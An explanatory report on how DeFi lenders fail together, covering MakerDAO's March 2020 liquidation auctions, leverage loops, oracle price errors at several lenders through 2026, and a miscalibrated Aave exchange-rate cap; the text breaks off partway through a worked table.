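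By Blocknative's count, near-zero bids won 1,462 of 3,994 auctions and took $8.32 million of collateral. Kjaeer measured how often the winning bid covered the debt and penalty. It did in 96.8% of ether auctions before the crash and in 29.6% on 12 and 13 March. Many auctions won by bids that weren't near zero must therefore also have failed to cover the debt and penalty.

The auctions failed in bursts. Almost 800 auctions ended between 15:00 and 16:00 on 12 March, and at least three quarters of them brought in practically nothing. The bidding worked quite well from 17:00 to 23:00. Between 01:00 and 02:00 the next morning, at least half of the auctions again brought in almost nothing.

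MakerDAO was left with bad debt of about 5.4 million DAI. To cover it, the lender created new units of MKR, the token whose holders vote on its rules, and by 29 March had sold 20,980 of them for 5.3 million DAI, diluting existing holders. Borrowers also lost money, because a working auction would have returned the collateral left after their debt and penalty. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) quotes an estimate that they received up to $2.5 million less than they should have. The two losses add up to nearly the $8.32 million that the near-zero bidders took.

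### Why the liquidators failed together

About four operators were running liquidation bots that day, according to MakerDAO's post-mortem.

| Operator | What happened |
|---|---|
| Maker Foundation, which developed the lender's software | Technical faults, made worse by congestion, kept its bot from bidding for several hours |
| A second operator | Ran out of DAI and could not bid for several hours, until it found more |
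| Two further operators | Submitted many near-zero bids |

With the first two out of action, nobody was left to outbid the others. The first two had different immediate problems, but both resulted from the same fall in the price of ether.

During the DAI shortage, liquidators and borrowers needed the same currency at the same time. All bids had to be in DAI, and a bid tied up that money until someone outbid it or the auction closed. A winner then had to sell the ether for more DAI before bidding again, mostly on centralised exchanges where transfers were delayed. Meanwhile, borrowers were buying DAI to repay their loans. *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (Klages-Mundt and Minca, 2019, later updated to include the crash) reports that they paid about 10% more than a dollar for each DAI. Every borrower who repaid a loan this way left less DAI for the liquidators, who needed it to clear the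 remaining loans.

Human intervention was slow too. Participants in the emergency call pleaded for more liquidators and considered shutting the system down, but any change to the auction rules had to wait 24 hours. One trader said his firm did not run a bot because the instructions were hard to follow. Another participant doubted that newcomers would bother, because they could expect the near-zero bidder to outbid them.

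Low profits in ordinary times may help explain why there were so few liquidators. On other days the typical auction fetched 97.4% of the market price, so the winner had less than 3% to cover fees, exchange costs and the risk of a price change. Kjaeer suggests such thin margins discourage people from setting up bots and committing capital. Borrowers benefited from the high prices every month, but the lender had few bidders when it needed them.

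Blocknative calls the liquidations an engineered event because bots had flooded the network with cheap transactions that apparently had no purpose. Those transactions are evidence of abusive traffic, but they don't establish who sent them or whether the senders meant to win the auctions. MakerDAO's post-mortem found insufficient evidence either way. Congestion, whether deliberate or not, could disable several liquidators at once because they all used the same network.

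### How much software did they share?

The evidence that the liquidators ran the same software is weak. According to MakerDAO's documentation, operators may use its liquidation bot, auction-keeper, unchanged or adapt it. Kjaeer notes that this bot had no proper strategy for setting fees on 12 March, and that developers merged an improved strategy into it the next day. CoinDesk (2020) reported that liquidators' bots in general were not calibrated for the jump in fees. But none of these sources identifies the code that the other three operators ran, and the near-zero bidders clearly had fee settings that worked.

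The design of auction-keeper shows how shared software can make operators more alike than they look. Each operator supplies a separate program that decides how much to bid, while auction-keeper sends the transactions and, by default, sets their fees. Two firms could therefore value ether differently and still have their transactions stuck for the same reason. The currently published version, which is newer than the crash, raises the fee on a delayed transaction by 12.5% every few blocks. Raising a fee from 30 to 300 gwei would take 20 such increases.

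The evidence of a shared weakness is better for fee estimates. Many bots set their fees using public services that estimate the fee a transaction needs. Blocknative found that some of these services estimated too low, partly because the queue was full of low-fee transactions that no block would ever include. Bots that relied on the same estimate would have underpaid together, even if their code was entirely different.

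MakerDAO's first remedies increased the number of liquidators, but it is less clear that they made liquidators more independent of one another. MakerDAO's *Episode 78* (2020) lists a presentation, held on 17 March, of a ready-packaged auction-keeper that was meant to be easier to install. Everyone who ran it with the standard settings would have shared its faults.

### Number and independence

Having many liquidators gives less protection when the same problem can stop them all. Suppose each liquidator is out of action 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all of them are out at once is 1% with two liquidators and 0.1% with three, and it keeps shrinking as more join. But if a shared problem, such as severe congestion, also stops every liquidator 1% of the time, that chance can't fall below 1%, however many join.

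| Liquidators | Chance that all fail, separate causes only | Chance that all fail, with the shared problem added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

Going from four liquidators to ten barely changes the last column. To get below 1%, the lender would need a liquidator that keeps working during congestion or a design that requires fewer transactions. The same arithmetic applies to any group of programs, including AI agents that run on the same language model.

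A shared problem is also hard to detect in ordinary data because it seldom occurs. Before March 2020, 606 of MakerDAO's 626 auctions covered their debt, and the 20 failures could easily have looked like unrelated accidents.

Zbandut and Goldstein (2026) make this point about DeFi lenders in general in *Vault as a credit instrument*. They cite research on 2,793 American companies, in which models based only on visible characteristics underestimated extreme numbers of defaults by a factor of about ten because the companies also shared a hidden source of risk. They argue that in DeFi this hidden source includes common price feeds and the limited capacity of a common group of liquidators. Health factors don't measure it because each describes a single loan. DeFi's history is too short to repeat the measurement, so the parallel has not yet been tested.

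### Liquidators in ordinary markets

Most published measurements of liquidators concern their speed and profit. Perez and colleagues found that the share of Compound liquidations that happened immediately rose from about 26% in 2019 to 70% in 2020. Over the whole period studied, liquidators cleared 85% of the eligible collateral within two blocks, or about half a minute, and 95% within sixteen blocks.

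These figures measure how well liquidators compete for a profitable loan, not how many loans they could handle in an hour when fees are high and their money is tied up. Kjaeer's results for MakerDAO show that the two can differ greatly, since most auctions started within minutes on the day that most of them failed.

Counts of liquidator addresses can also overstate how many operators are active at once. Of the addresses that Qin and colleagues counted, only 140 carried out liquidations on MakerDAO over two years, and only about four operators were active there on 12 March 2020. The other addresses may have belonged to the same operators, or to people who had not yet started or had already given up. Profits were also concentrated, with a single address earning $5.84 million, about 9% of all the profit in the study, from 112 liquidations.

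Liquidators could also take more collateral than they needed to on Compound, which, like Aave, limited a liquidation to half the debt, and on the exchange dYdX, which had no limit. To compare the cost to borrowers, Qin and colleagues divided liquidators' monthly profit by the amount of collateral in each market, and found that dYdX was the worst for borrowers. MakerDAO's auctions were cheaper for borrowers than Compound's fixed discount in every month except March 2020, when liquidators on MakerDAO made $13.13 million. Auctions rely on competition between bidders to protect borrowers, and that competition disappeared that month.

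More recent studies mostly measure platforms rather than operators. Zbandut and Goldstein summarise a comparison by Iftikhar and colleagues from 2021 to 2024. A 1% rise in liquidations went with a 0.01% fall in deposits on older Ethereum lending platforms, but with a 0.07% rise on newer versions running on Arbitrum, a cheaper and faster network built on Ethereum. Zbandut and Goldstein attribute the difference to better risk settings and fewer failed liquidations. That is plausible, but the newer platforms were also attracting customers for other reasons, and daily totals cannot show whether their liquidators would survive a shared fault.

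MakerDAO changed its auctions several times. It first extended the time allowed for a higher bid from ten minutes to six hours, which gave delayed bids time to arrive but also tied up liquidators' DAI for longer. In August 2020 it capped the debt in auction at any one time at 20 million DAI. The cap was not tested in Kjaeer's data, which run to November 2020 and show a peak of 391,928 DAI.

In a later redesign, the price starts high and falls until someone buys, and the buyer can pay with a flash loan, so liquidators no longer need their own stock of DAI, as ChainSecurity explains in its review of the code. This removes one of the two weak points of March 2020, but liquidators still need space in a block. Those who use flash loans must also sell the collateral immediately, so if the exchanges on the blockchain run short of buyers, they will all struggle to sell at the same time.

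### How borrowers end up in the same position

Borrowers also end up with similar positions without coordinating, commonly through leverage loops, in which they repeatedly borrow against a token to buy more of it. Suppose a borrower starts with $1,000, can borrow 75% of each deposit, and faces a liquidation threshold of 0.80. Each round adds three quarters as much as the previous one.

| Rounds of borrowing | Total collateral | Debt | Health factor | Price fall that allows liquidation |
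|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,750 | $750 | 1.87 | 46% |
| 3 | $2,734 | $1,734 | 1.26 | 21% |
| 5 | $3,288 | $2,288 | 1.15 | 13% |
| 10 | $3,831 | $2,831 | 1.08 | 8% |
| No limit | $4,000 | $3,000 | 1.07 | 6% |

If the token earns 3% a year and the loan costs 2%, every extra dollar in the loop adds a cent of profit a year. Each borrower therefore has a reason to keep borrowing up to the limit, which the lender sets for the token and applies to everyone. A person with $1,000 and a fund with $10 million will reach the same health factor and can be liquidated after the same percentage fall. A lender may have thousands of separate loans that all fail within a few percentage points of each other as the token's price falls.

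In June 2020, Compound began to hand out its own token, COMP, to people who deposited or borrowed, which gave them a reason to borrow more. From July, the payments depended on how much they borrowed. Perez and colleagues found 2,141 accounts running loops, in which users borrowed against their deposits and deposited what they had borrowed. These accounts' deposits totaled over $600 million, roughly half of everything deposited on Compound. The largest depositor had put in $342 million, of which only about $55 million was original money. From the start of July, between $350 million and $600 million of collateral was within 5% of liquidation.

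Chiu and Danisman found that loops are still common on Aave and that few users run them. This concentration makes the loans easier to monitor than thousands of small ones would be, but it also lets the decisions of a few users affect the whole market.

### How trouble spreads between lenders

Compound and MakerDAO, both lenders, then harmed each other's customers through a shared token, MakerDAO's DAI. Many of the loops used DAI. When DAI rises above a dollar, holders normally sell it for a profit, and the price comes back down. In the summer of 2020, they could earn more by leaving it on Compound and collecting COMP, so fewer people sold and the price stayed high.

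That hurt people who had borrowed DAI, because their debts were now worth more. Many had assumed the price would hardly move and had kept only slightly more collateral than the minimum. On 29 July 2020 DAI moved well away from a dollar, and Compound had one of its largest days of liquidations up to then. Users pursuing the same reward had disturbed the price their strategy depended on, without any fault in MakerDAO's or Compound's software.

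A token that permanently loses value can do more damage, and it can reach several lenders by three routes:

- **Sales:** liquidators of every lender that accepts the token sell it in the same markets, so liquidations at one lender lower the health factors at the others.
- **Bad debt:** if the price falls too fast for liquidators to act, each lender has loans that the collateral no longer covers.
- **Withdrawals:** depositors can all see the losses on the public ledger, and those who leave first get paid in full. Once borrowers hold everything in a pool, Zbandut and Goldstein note, the software blocks further withdrawals, even by depositors who never touched the token.

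The third route can affect people whose own loans are sound. Someone who planned to rescue a loan at one lender with stablecoins held at another may be unable to withdraw them.

Backing a loan with several kinds of collateral helps protect it when a single token falls in price. Qin and colleagues simulated falls in the price of ether in April 2021 and found that much less collateral became eligible for liquidation on Aave than on Compound, although the two had similar rules and sizes. Aave's borrowers more often backed a loan with a mixture of tokens.

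The benefit depends on how closely the tokens move together. For a number n of equally volatile tokens with the same correlation between each pair, the mixture is only as steady as a smaller number of fully independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Ten tokens with a correlation of 0.3 provide as much diversification as 2.7 independent ones. Garcia Seuma measured correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 at the onset of most crashes, and at those levels ten tokens provide only as much diversification as 1.1 to 1.2 independent ones.

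Days after the March 2020 crash, MakerDAO's token holders voted to accept USDC as collateral because its price did not follow the crypto market. USDC is a stablecoin that a company backs with reserves held outside the blockchain. It keeps its value when ether falls, as long as the company has the reserves and continues to honour the tokens. The change made MakerDAO less exposed to the price of ether but dependent on that company.

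## What happens when many programs trust the same price?

When an oracle supplies a wrong price, every program that relies on it makes the same mistake. MakerDAO's liquidators failed in March 2020 because congestion and a shortage of DAI stopped them from bidding. A wrong price can do as much damage even when every program works as designed. The lender's software uses the wrong price to calculate the health factor, and liquidators then take collateral from borrowers whose loans were sound, or a borrower borrows far more than the collateral is worth.

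Oracles have given lenders misleading prices in four main ways. People have deliberately moved prices in markets with little trading. Feeds, and the software that checks them, have had faults. Some prices were genuine but came from a market out of line with the others. And some lenders fixed a price in advance, which hid a real loss.

### What a wrong price does to a loan

Who loses depends on which price is wrong and in which direction. In the earlier example, a borrower owes $14,000 against 10 ETH, with a threshold of 0.80 and a liquidation bonus of 5%. Suppose ether is really worth $2,000, the debt is in DAI worth $1 each, and liquidators take as much as Aave's older rules allow.

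| Price the contract uses | Health factor | Borrower's loss | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices | 1.14 | None | None |
| ETH at $1,600 | 0.91 | $4,375 | None |
| ETH at $1,000 | 0.57 | $6,000 | $4,476 |
| ETH at $4,000 | 2.29 | None | Up to $12,000 |
| DAI at $1.15 | 0.99 | $1,453 | None |

If the contract uses a price of $1,600 for ether, a liquidator repays the whole $14,000 and receives ether that the contract values at $14,700 but that is really worth $18,375. The lender gets its money back, and the borrower bears the loss. If the contract uses $1,000, it values all 10 ETH at only $10,000, so a liquidator can take them for $9,524. That doesn't cover the debt, and the lender loses the rest.

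At $4,000, the borrower can draw up to $32,000 against ether worth $20,000 and has no reason to repay. (Lenders usually cap new borrowing somewhat below the liquidation threshold, which would make the loss a little smaller.) In the last row, the price of ether is right but the price of the debt is too high, which alone brings the health factor below 1.

Liquidation bots constantly scan for loans with a health factor below 1, so a price error that makes loans look unsafe triggers liquidations within a block or two. A price error that makes collateral look too valuable does no harm until somebody borrows against it, and in the worst cases the borrower caused the error.

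### Prices from markets with little trading

A single purchase can set the price in a market where hardly anybody trades. This happened on 22 February 2026 to YieldBlox, a lending pool on the platform Blend, which runs on the Stellar blockchain. The pool accepted USTRY, a token linked to US Treasury debt, as collateral. Bankless' *Lending Market 'Blend' Suffers $10M+ Exploit* reports that the price of USTRY rose from $1.05 to over $100 and that the loss was about $10.8 million. Blockaid, a security firm that took part in the response, writes in *73% Quarantined* that no other orders were left in the market to anchor the price.

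The lender's software correctly compared the collateral with the debt before approving the loan, but it used the wrong value for the collateral. Rekt's *Yieldblox* describes one position in which the pool valued collateral worth about $13,654 at $1.37 million. Stellar's validators, who run the network, later froze part of the money, and Blockaid's title refers to that share.

A larger error occurred on 17 September 2026 at Nostra, a lender on the Ethereum-based network Starknet. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) cites an independent reconstruction in which Nostra's oracle overstated the price of NSTR, the lender's own token, by a factor of about 8,306. One account borrowed roughly $3.5 million in six other tokens against NSTR worth about $421.

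Nostra could have rejected this loan even without a more accurate price. All the NSTR that could have backed it, meaning every token in circulation, was worth about $550,000 that morning, and the loan was more than six times that. A dollar cap on total borrowing against NSTR, set well below $550,000, would have kept the loss small whatever price the oracle reported.

In March 2025, Nostra had already paused borrowing against two other tokens because its oracle had overstated their value about threefold, and it acknowledged that it had no fallback price source. Pragma, which runs the oracle, says it had also warned Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk. Nostra paused its market after the loss and, six days later, had neither reopened it nor published a post-mortem.

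The best-known case of this kind is Mango Markets, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. According to Sigma Prime's *Oracles and Pricing*, a trader drove up the price of the exchange's token, MNGO, in October 2022 and made about $110 million. A New York jury convicted the trader of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but the trial judge overturned the convictions in May 2025. On the wire fraud charge, the judge found that prosecutors had not proved that the trader made a false statement to Mango, whose software lent automatically to anyone whose collateral was worth enough at the oracle's price.

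Such failures are frequent, but many are small. The *Onchain Security Roundup* from Nexus Mutual, a company that offers cover against such losses, lists four incidents involving oracles or market prices in the week or so from 31 August 2026. They cost about $5.5 million in total. Of that, $4.9 million was lost at Injective, a blockchain for trading, where a bookkeeping fault contributed to the loss. The largest loss in the list, about $318 million at Liquid Network, had nothing to do with prices, and the attacker returned most of it.

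One of the small cases shows how quickly other people's programs can exploit an error. At Secured Finance, a lender that lost about $133,000, the first attempt to profit from a wrong price failed. Seconds later, someone else's bot detected the opportunity and took the largest share.

### Faulty feeds and faulty checks

A lender can suffer the same loss when the market price is normal. Bonzo Lend, on the Hedera blockchain, relied on an oracle from Supra. On the evening of 10 July 2026, New York time, Supra's software accepted an unauthorised price for the SAUCE token. The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) reports that the price was about a trillion times too high.

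| Time, 10 July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 20:40 | An account deposits 250 SAUCE, worth a few dollars |
| 20:51 | The wrong price reaches the blockchain, and the account borrows about $9.05 million within seconds |
| 21:36 | A legitimate update restores the correct price |
| 21:41 | Bonzo pauses its lending pool |

The borrowing took eight seconds, according to The Defiant's *Bonzo Lend Loses $9M on Hedera in Supra Oracle Exploit*. The wrong price remained in use for another 45 minutes. During that time a second account borrowed about $1 million, and its owner then told Bonzo they would return the money. Supra has since repaired its software. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bonzo Lend exploited for $9 million in oracle attack* notes that Bonzo promised to reimburse users with help from the Hedera Foundation.

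At Vesu, another lender on Starknet, borrowers lost money instead. Pragma's oracle briefly supplied wrong prices on 4 September 2026, and liquidators closed 47 positions in several pools, according to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026). The $3 million in the title is the collateral affected, probably more than the borrowers lost, because the liquidators also repaid debt. Vesu said that its own contracts had worked as intended and that it was trying to recover money for the borrowers.

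Vesu had the kind of protection that security reviewers recommend. According to OpenZeppelin (2025), it used the median price from several sources and checked how many sources had reported and how recent the data were. ChainSecurity's *VESU VesuV2 Audit* lists these checks as settings that can differ for each asset. Either the checks could not detect this kind of error, or the settings in the affected pools were too loose to catch it.

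Vesu and Nostra lost money 13 days apart, and both lenders got prices from Pragma. Asymmetric Research lists zkLend and Nostra, which it describes as the two largest lenders on Starknet, among Pragma's customers. No published account links the two losses to a single fault, and Nostra's loss began with a manipulated market. But borrowers who spread their loans across Starknet's lenders to reduce risk would still have depended on one company for prices.

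Errors can also enter through the code that turns a feed into a usable price. Moonwell, a lender, lost $1.78 million in February 2026 because its software valued cbETH, a token that represents staked ether, far too low. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) attributes the error to code that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write. The summary is AI-generated, and Claude's involvement in the code doesn't establish whether the model or a human co-author made the mistake, or who reviewed it. The case matches the third row of the earlier table, where a price far below the true one costs both the lender and the borrowers money.

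In March 2026, a smaller pricing error at Aave led liquidators to wrongly seize about $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026).

### Genuine prices from an unrepresentative market

In November 2020, borrowers on Compound lost money because of a price that came from actual trades. DAI briefly reached about $1.30 on Coinbase, the exchange that supplied Compound's price, while it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. People who had borrowed DAI then appeared to owe up to 30% more. In the worked example, a rise of about 14% is enough to make the loan eligible for liquidation.

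Qin and colleagues calculated that liquidators made $8.38 million from the irregular price, about 13% of all the liquidation profit in their two-year study. The true profit may have been higher, because they valued both the debt and the collateral at the lender's own oracle prices and so counted only the liquidation bonus. A liquidator who bought DAI for about a dollar and used it to repay debt that Compound valued at $1.30 also gained the difference. In the table's last row, the bonus is about $403 at the contract's prices, but the liquidator's real gain is $1,453, the same amount the borrower lost.

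A crime unrelated to the lender can also make a market unrepresentative. On 13 April 2026, somebody created a large amount of fraudulent DOT, the Polkadot network's token, on Ethereum, and the price there swung wildly. As a result, a borrower at the lender Interlay lost a position. In *Urgent Proposal* (2026), the borrower complains that Interlay's oracle used Ethereum prices for a related token, vDOT, when an accurate price was available on vDOT's own network. This is one side's account, but it evidently convinced Interlay's voters, who passed *Compensation Claim for Wrongful Liquidation Caused by Oracle Failure* (2026).

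During the record crash of October 2025, the lender Venus had a similar problem with WBETH, a token that represents staked ether. WBETH's oracle price fell sharply at 21:43 UTC on 10 October and returned to normal at around 23:30, according to *Affected Users and Repayment*, a post on Venus's forum. Venus's software treated sound loans as undercollateralised, and liquidators liquidated them.

Deciding whom to repay was difficult. The post reports an initial count of 65 liquidations, then a broader definition, agreed with Venus, that covered anyone who held WBETH as collateral and was liquidated in that period, even if the liquidator took a different token. The broader definition makes sense because one wrong price lowers the health factor of the whole loan. But ether was also falling at the time, so some of these borrowers might have lost their collateral even with a correct price. Separating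 the two groups would require recalculating each loan with the price the oracle should have used.

### Live prices and fixed prices

Binance made the same kind of error on a much larger scale that evening. It valued the dollar token USDe using trades on its own exchange, where the price fell to about 65 cents while staying close to a dollar on other large markets. Traders who had posted USDe as collateral lost positions as a result. Binance later announced payments of about $283 million to customers who had used USDe, WBETH or BNSOL as collateral.

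Aave also held a lot of USDe as collateral, but reportedly valued it at the price of USDT, another dollar stablecoin. The fall on Binance therefore did not change the health factors of Aave's borrowers, and they avoided the liquidations that Binance's customers suffered. USDe soon recovered on Binance, so the price Aave had chosen beforehand proved more accurate than Binance's live one.

A similar choice led to losses less than a month later. Stream Finance, which issued a dollar token called xUSD, announced in early November 2025 that an outside fund manager had lost about $93 million of its assets. The token lost most of its value within days. Several lending markets had reportedly fixed its price, so the health factors of loans against it did not reflect the drop, and the loans did not qualify for liquidation. Depositors in those markets bore the loss.

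The case of the stablecoin project Resolv shows more clearly how much lenders can lose by relying on a fixed price. In March 2026, after an exploit of about $25 million, an oracle still valued Resolv's token wstUSR at $1.13 when it was trading at $0.63, according to The Defiant's *Pendle Oracle Move Liquidates $36 Million*. With a liquidation threshold of 90%, for example, a lender using the oracle's price would treat a debt of $1.02 per token as safe. If the borrower did not repay, the lender would lose about 39 cents per token. The lender Fluid alone had more than $10 million of bad debt.

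The same article is mainly about a live price that protected lenders at the borrowers' expense. The platform Pendle splits interest-bearing tokens into two parts. One part, the principal token, pays a fixed amount on a set date. Borrowers on the lending platform Morpho had used principal tokens based on reUSD, a dollar token, for leverage loops. They had borrowed $52.2 million against $67.5 million of collateral, but the market that set the token's price held only $8.97 million.

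On 25 August 2026, a trader's purchases in that small market pushed the token's price down by 2.8%. Many borrowers had a health factor of 1.03 or less, so a fall of under 3% could make their loans eligible for liquidation. Between 04:37 and 04:51 UTC, liquidators repaid $36.1 million of debt in 33 liquidations, and no bad debt remained. Three borrowers accounted for about 85% of the repaid debt, and one liquidator contract handled 96% of the repayments.

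Morpho's oracle compared two prices and used the lower one. One was the average market price over the preceding 15 minutes. The other followed a fixed curve that reached $1 on the payout date in December and gave about $0.98 on the day of the liquidations. reUSD itself had lost no value, but the market average fell to $0.9647, so the oracle switched to that price. If the oracle had used only the curve, the borrowers would have kept their positions.

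Pendle and Steakhouse Financial, which had configured the oracle, said the oracle had worked as designed. One analyst argued that the trader whose purchases moved the price also ran the liquidator and gained at least $360,000. reUSD's issuer was investigating, and none of the platforms involved had said manipulation occurred. Anyone could have noticed the mismatch in size beforehand. Eight days earlier, a user of Morpho's forum had pointed out how little money was available in the lending market compared with the amount borrowed.

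These cases differ mainly in whether the fall in price reflected a real loss.

| | The price recovers | The loss is real |
|---|---|---|
| **Live price** | Borrowers lose collateral needlessly (Binance and USDe, Venus and WBETH) | Liquidators can act, if the price falls slowly enough and they can find buyers |
| **Fixed price** | Borrowers keep their positions (Aave and USDe) | Lenders go on treating bad loans as safe (Stream's xUSD, Resolv's wstUSR) |

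A lender has to choose a row before anyone knows which column applies. In the first minutes, a temporary shortage of buyers and a real shortfall in the reserves both look like a dollar token trading below a dollar. Evidence that would distinguish them, such as an audit of the reserves, takes hours or weeks to arrive, and a borrower's 3% margin can be gone by then.

The two prices also measure different things. A live price is what the last buyer paid, and a fixed one is usually an estimate of what the issuer will eventually pay out. Neither measures what a liquidator would get for selling a large amount today. In the Pendle case, liquidators received 38.6 million principal tokens, worth about $37 million at the market price. Nobody could have sold that many in a market holding $9 million without pushing the price much lower. So the live price was probably below the December payout but above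 what a quick sale would have raised per token.

Steakhouse prefers live prices for its own lending vaults and told The Defiant that the vaults had no bad debt after about $238 million of liquidations on Morpho in late January and early February 2026. That is encouraging, but Steakhouse has an interest in reporting it, and bad debt measures only lenders' losses, not whether the liquidations were necessary. Steakhouse also acknowledged in a 2025 forum post that market prices are "often thinly traded and can be manipulated."

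A lender can also refuse new loans against the token when the two prices diverge, while leaving existing loans alone. That would have limited the damage at Fluid without forcing anybody to sell. But the existing loans would still be short of collateral if the loss proved real, and depositors who understood this would have a reason to withdraw before others did.

### What averages, extra sources and limits can do

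Lenders defend themselves against bad prices mainly by averaging prices over time, combining several sources and limiting how far a price may move. Each method catches some errors but also slows the response to a real fall in prices.

| Method | Works best against | Gives little protection when | Delay after a real fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over a period | A brief swing in a busy market | One trade dominates the period | Up to the length of the period |
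| Median of several sources | A fault in a minority of them | Half of them are wrong, or they share an origin | Until more than half have reported the fall |
| Limit on each change | A sudden, absurd price | The error is small or builds up in steps | One or more further updates |

YieldBlox relied on a feed that combined trades over 300 seconds. There was almost no other trading in USTRY, so one trade largely determined the feed's price. A longer period would have helped only if it had included other trades. Pendle's guidance for lenders recommends averaging over 15 or 30 minutes and choosing a market with plenty of trading. The reUSD oracle followed the advice on averaging, but its market was small compared with the loans that depended on it.

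Averaging the price can delay liquidation of the example loan, which becomes eligible when ether reaches $1,750. Suppose ether drops at once from $1,800 to $1,400 and stays there. A 15-minute average falls to $1,750 after about two minutes, but a liquidator who repaid $7,000 then would receive 4.2 ETH, worth only $5,880 at the real price. Liquidation becomes profitable only when the average falls below $1,470, more than 12 minutes after the drop. If ether fell further during the wait, the lender would bear much of the extra loss.

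Combining price sources works only if most of them are right. Rekt reports that Nostra's oracle blended a wrong price of about $99 with a correct one of a fraction of a cent. The average of the two is close to $50, thousands of times too high. Using the median would have given the same result, because the median of two numbers is their average. With three independent sources, two of them correct, the median would have been close to the true price.

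The YieldBlox feed contained four recent entries for USTRY, two at $1.06 and two at $106.74. The lender's software used the latest entry. Even the median would have been $53.90, about 50 times the correct price, because both wrong entries came from the same trade. Adding price sources that copy one another doesn't add protection, just as adding liquidators doesn't help if they all depend on the same congested network.

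Requiring more sources creates a different problem when exchanges go offline, as they tend to do in a crash. If too few report, the lender must either accept a price from those that remain or go without a new one, in which case health factors don't change and liquidations stop. A limit on the age of a price forces the same choice. In a fast market, a price only a few minutes old can be badly wrong, but a lender that rejects it has no better price to use.

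Limits on price changes are the most effective defence against the largest errors. A rule that rejected any price more than twice the previous one would have stopped the wrong prices at Bonzo, Nostra and YieldBlox, provided the lender kept using the last good price instead of gradually moving to the new one. It would not have caught a 2.8% fall in the reUSD market. Tighter limits can also fail. Harvest Finance, which invested deposits automatically, had a check set at 3%, but Sigma Prime reports that an attacker took $24 million by repeating a smaller distortion many times.

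A tight limit also delays the response to a real crash. If a feed can fall by no more than 10% at each update, it needs seven updates to follow a price that has halved. That takes seven minutes if the feed updates every minute, or seven hours if it updates every hour. Some feeds instead have a fixed floor, so in the deepest crashes they keep reporting the floor price while the market trades below it.

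Leverage loops leave very little room for any of these delays. In April 2026 Steakhouse moved its bitcoin and ether markets to Chainlink feeds that publish a new price after a 2% change. Normal imprecision of that size hardly matters to a borrower whose collateral can fall by 20% before liquidation, but it uses up two thirds of a 3% margin.

Some oracles accept an answer as true unless somebody challenges it during a waiting period. Cozy Finance, which sold cover against events such as hacks, used one of these. On 2 September 2026 an attacker reported hacks that had not happened. Anyone could have checked the reports during the next five days, but Nexus Mutual found that Cozy was largely abandoned and that nobody was monitoring it. The attacker collected $170,186 when the period ended.

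## Can an automated safeguard cause the failure it was built to prevent?

On 10 March 2026, a safeguard against false prices caused Aave's lending software to value a sound collateral token 2.85% too low for about four hours. Liquidators closed loans that had been safe a moment earlier. Nobody was manipulating the market, and the underlying price feeds worked normally. The error arose because a second safeguard held back the change to one half of a setting while the other half changed in full.

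### A ceiling on the exchange rate

The token, wstETH, represents staked ether, which its owners have locked up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. The rewards build up inside the token, so one wstETH is worth slightly more ether each week. In March 2026 the exchange rate was about 1.229 ether per wstETH. Aave values the token by multiplying this rate by the dollar price of ether.

Anyone who could inflate the exchange rate could borrow against value that didn't exist, so Aave puts a ceiling on it. The component that does this is called CAPO (Correlated Asset Price Oracle). It starts from the rate on a past date and allows for a fixed maximum of growth since then:

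cap = reference rate × (1 + maximum yearly growth × years since the reference date)

If the reported rate is higher than the cap, Aave uses the cap instead.

The cap becomes looser when nobody updates the reference, because the real rate grows more slowly than the cap allows. Chaos Labs, then one of Aave's two paid risk managers, gave wstETH as an example in *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025). Its cap allowed growth of 9.68% a year, far more than wstETH was earning, so the exchange rate could have jumped by about 9% before the cap took effect. Chaos Labs proposed that its software refresh the reference regularly, and Aave's token holders backed the idea in July 2025.

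### The arithmetic of the first update

Automatic updates add a risk, because anyone who took over the software could raise the cap. A second safeguard therefore limits how far one update can raise the reference rate. The proposal set this limit at 5% every 14 days, but the live version allowed 3% every three days.

LlamaRisk, Aave's other risk manager, reports in *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) that token holders' authorisation took effect on the morning of 10 March. The software made its first update about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC.

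Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) gives the figures. The stored reference rate was 1.1572, and the software calculated that it should be 1.2282, the actual exchange rate seven days earlier. That required a rise of 6.1%, but the limit allowed only 3%:

1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919

No such limit applied to the reference date, which moved all the way to 3 March. The contract now treated 1.1919 as the exchange rate on that day, when the real one had been about 1.2282. Seven days of permitted growth added very little:

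1.1919 × (1 + 0.087 × 7 ÷ 365) = 1.1939

The growth rate of 8.7% is an inference from the published result. It fits the earlier rate of 9.68% after the 10% reduction that a single update could make. The true exchange rate was about 1.2289, so the cap was 2.85% too low.

The same formula shows what other settings would have done.

| Setting | Reference rate | Age of reference | Cap | Compared with the true rate |
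|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended update | 1.2282 | 7 days | 1.2302 | 0.1% above |
| Actual update | 1.1919 | 7 days | 1.1939 | 2.85% below |
| Same rate with an older date | 1.1919 | About 130 days | 1.2289 | Equal |
| Original 5% limit | 1.2151 | 7 days | 1.2171 | 1.0% below |

The 3% limit made the error almost three times as large, even though it looks more cautious than the 5% one. The error would soon have corrected itself. A second update three days later could have raised the reference rate to about 1.2277, enough to lift the cap just above the true rate, but the liquidations would already have been over for three days.

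### Why a 2.85% error was enough

Many holders of wstETH use it in leverage loops, borrowing WETH (ether in token form) against it. The collateral and the debt both follow the price of ether, so even a crash in ether barely changes the health factor. In a setting called E-Mode, Aave lets people borrow more when the two assets are this closely related, and it pays liquidators a bonus of only 1%.

Suppose a borrower has deposited 100 wstETH and owes 114.5 WETH, with a liquidation threshold of 0.95.

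| | At the true rate | At the capped rate |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one wstETH, in ether | 1.2289 | 1.1939 |
| Value of the collateral, in ether | 122.89 | 119.39 |
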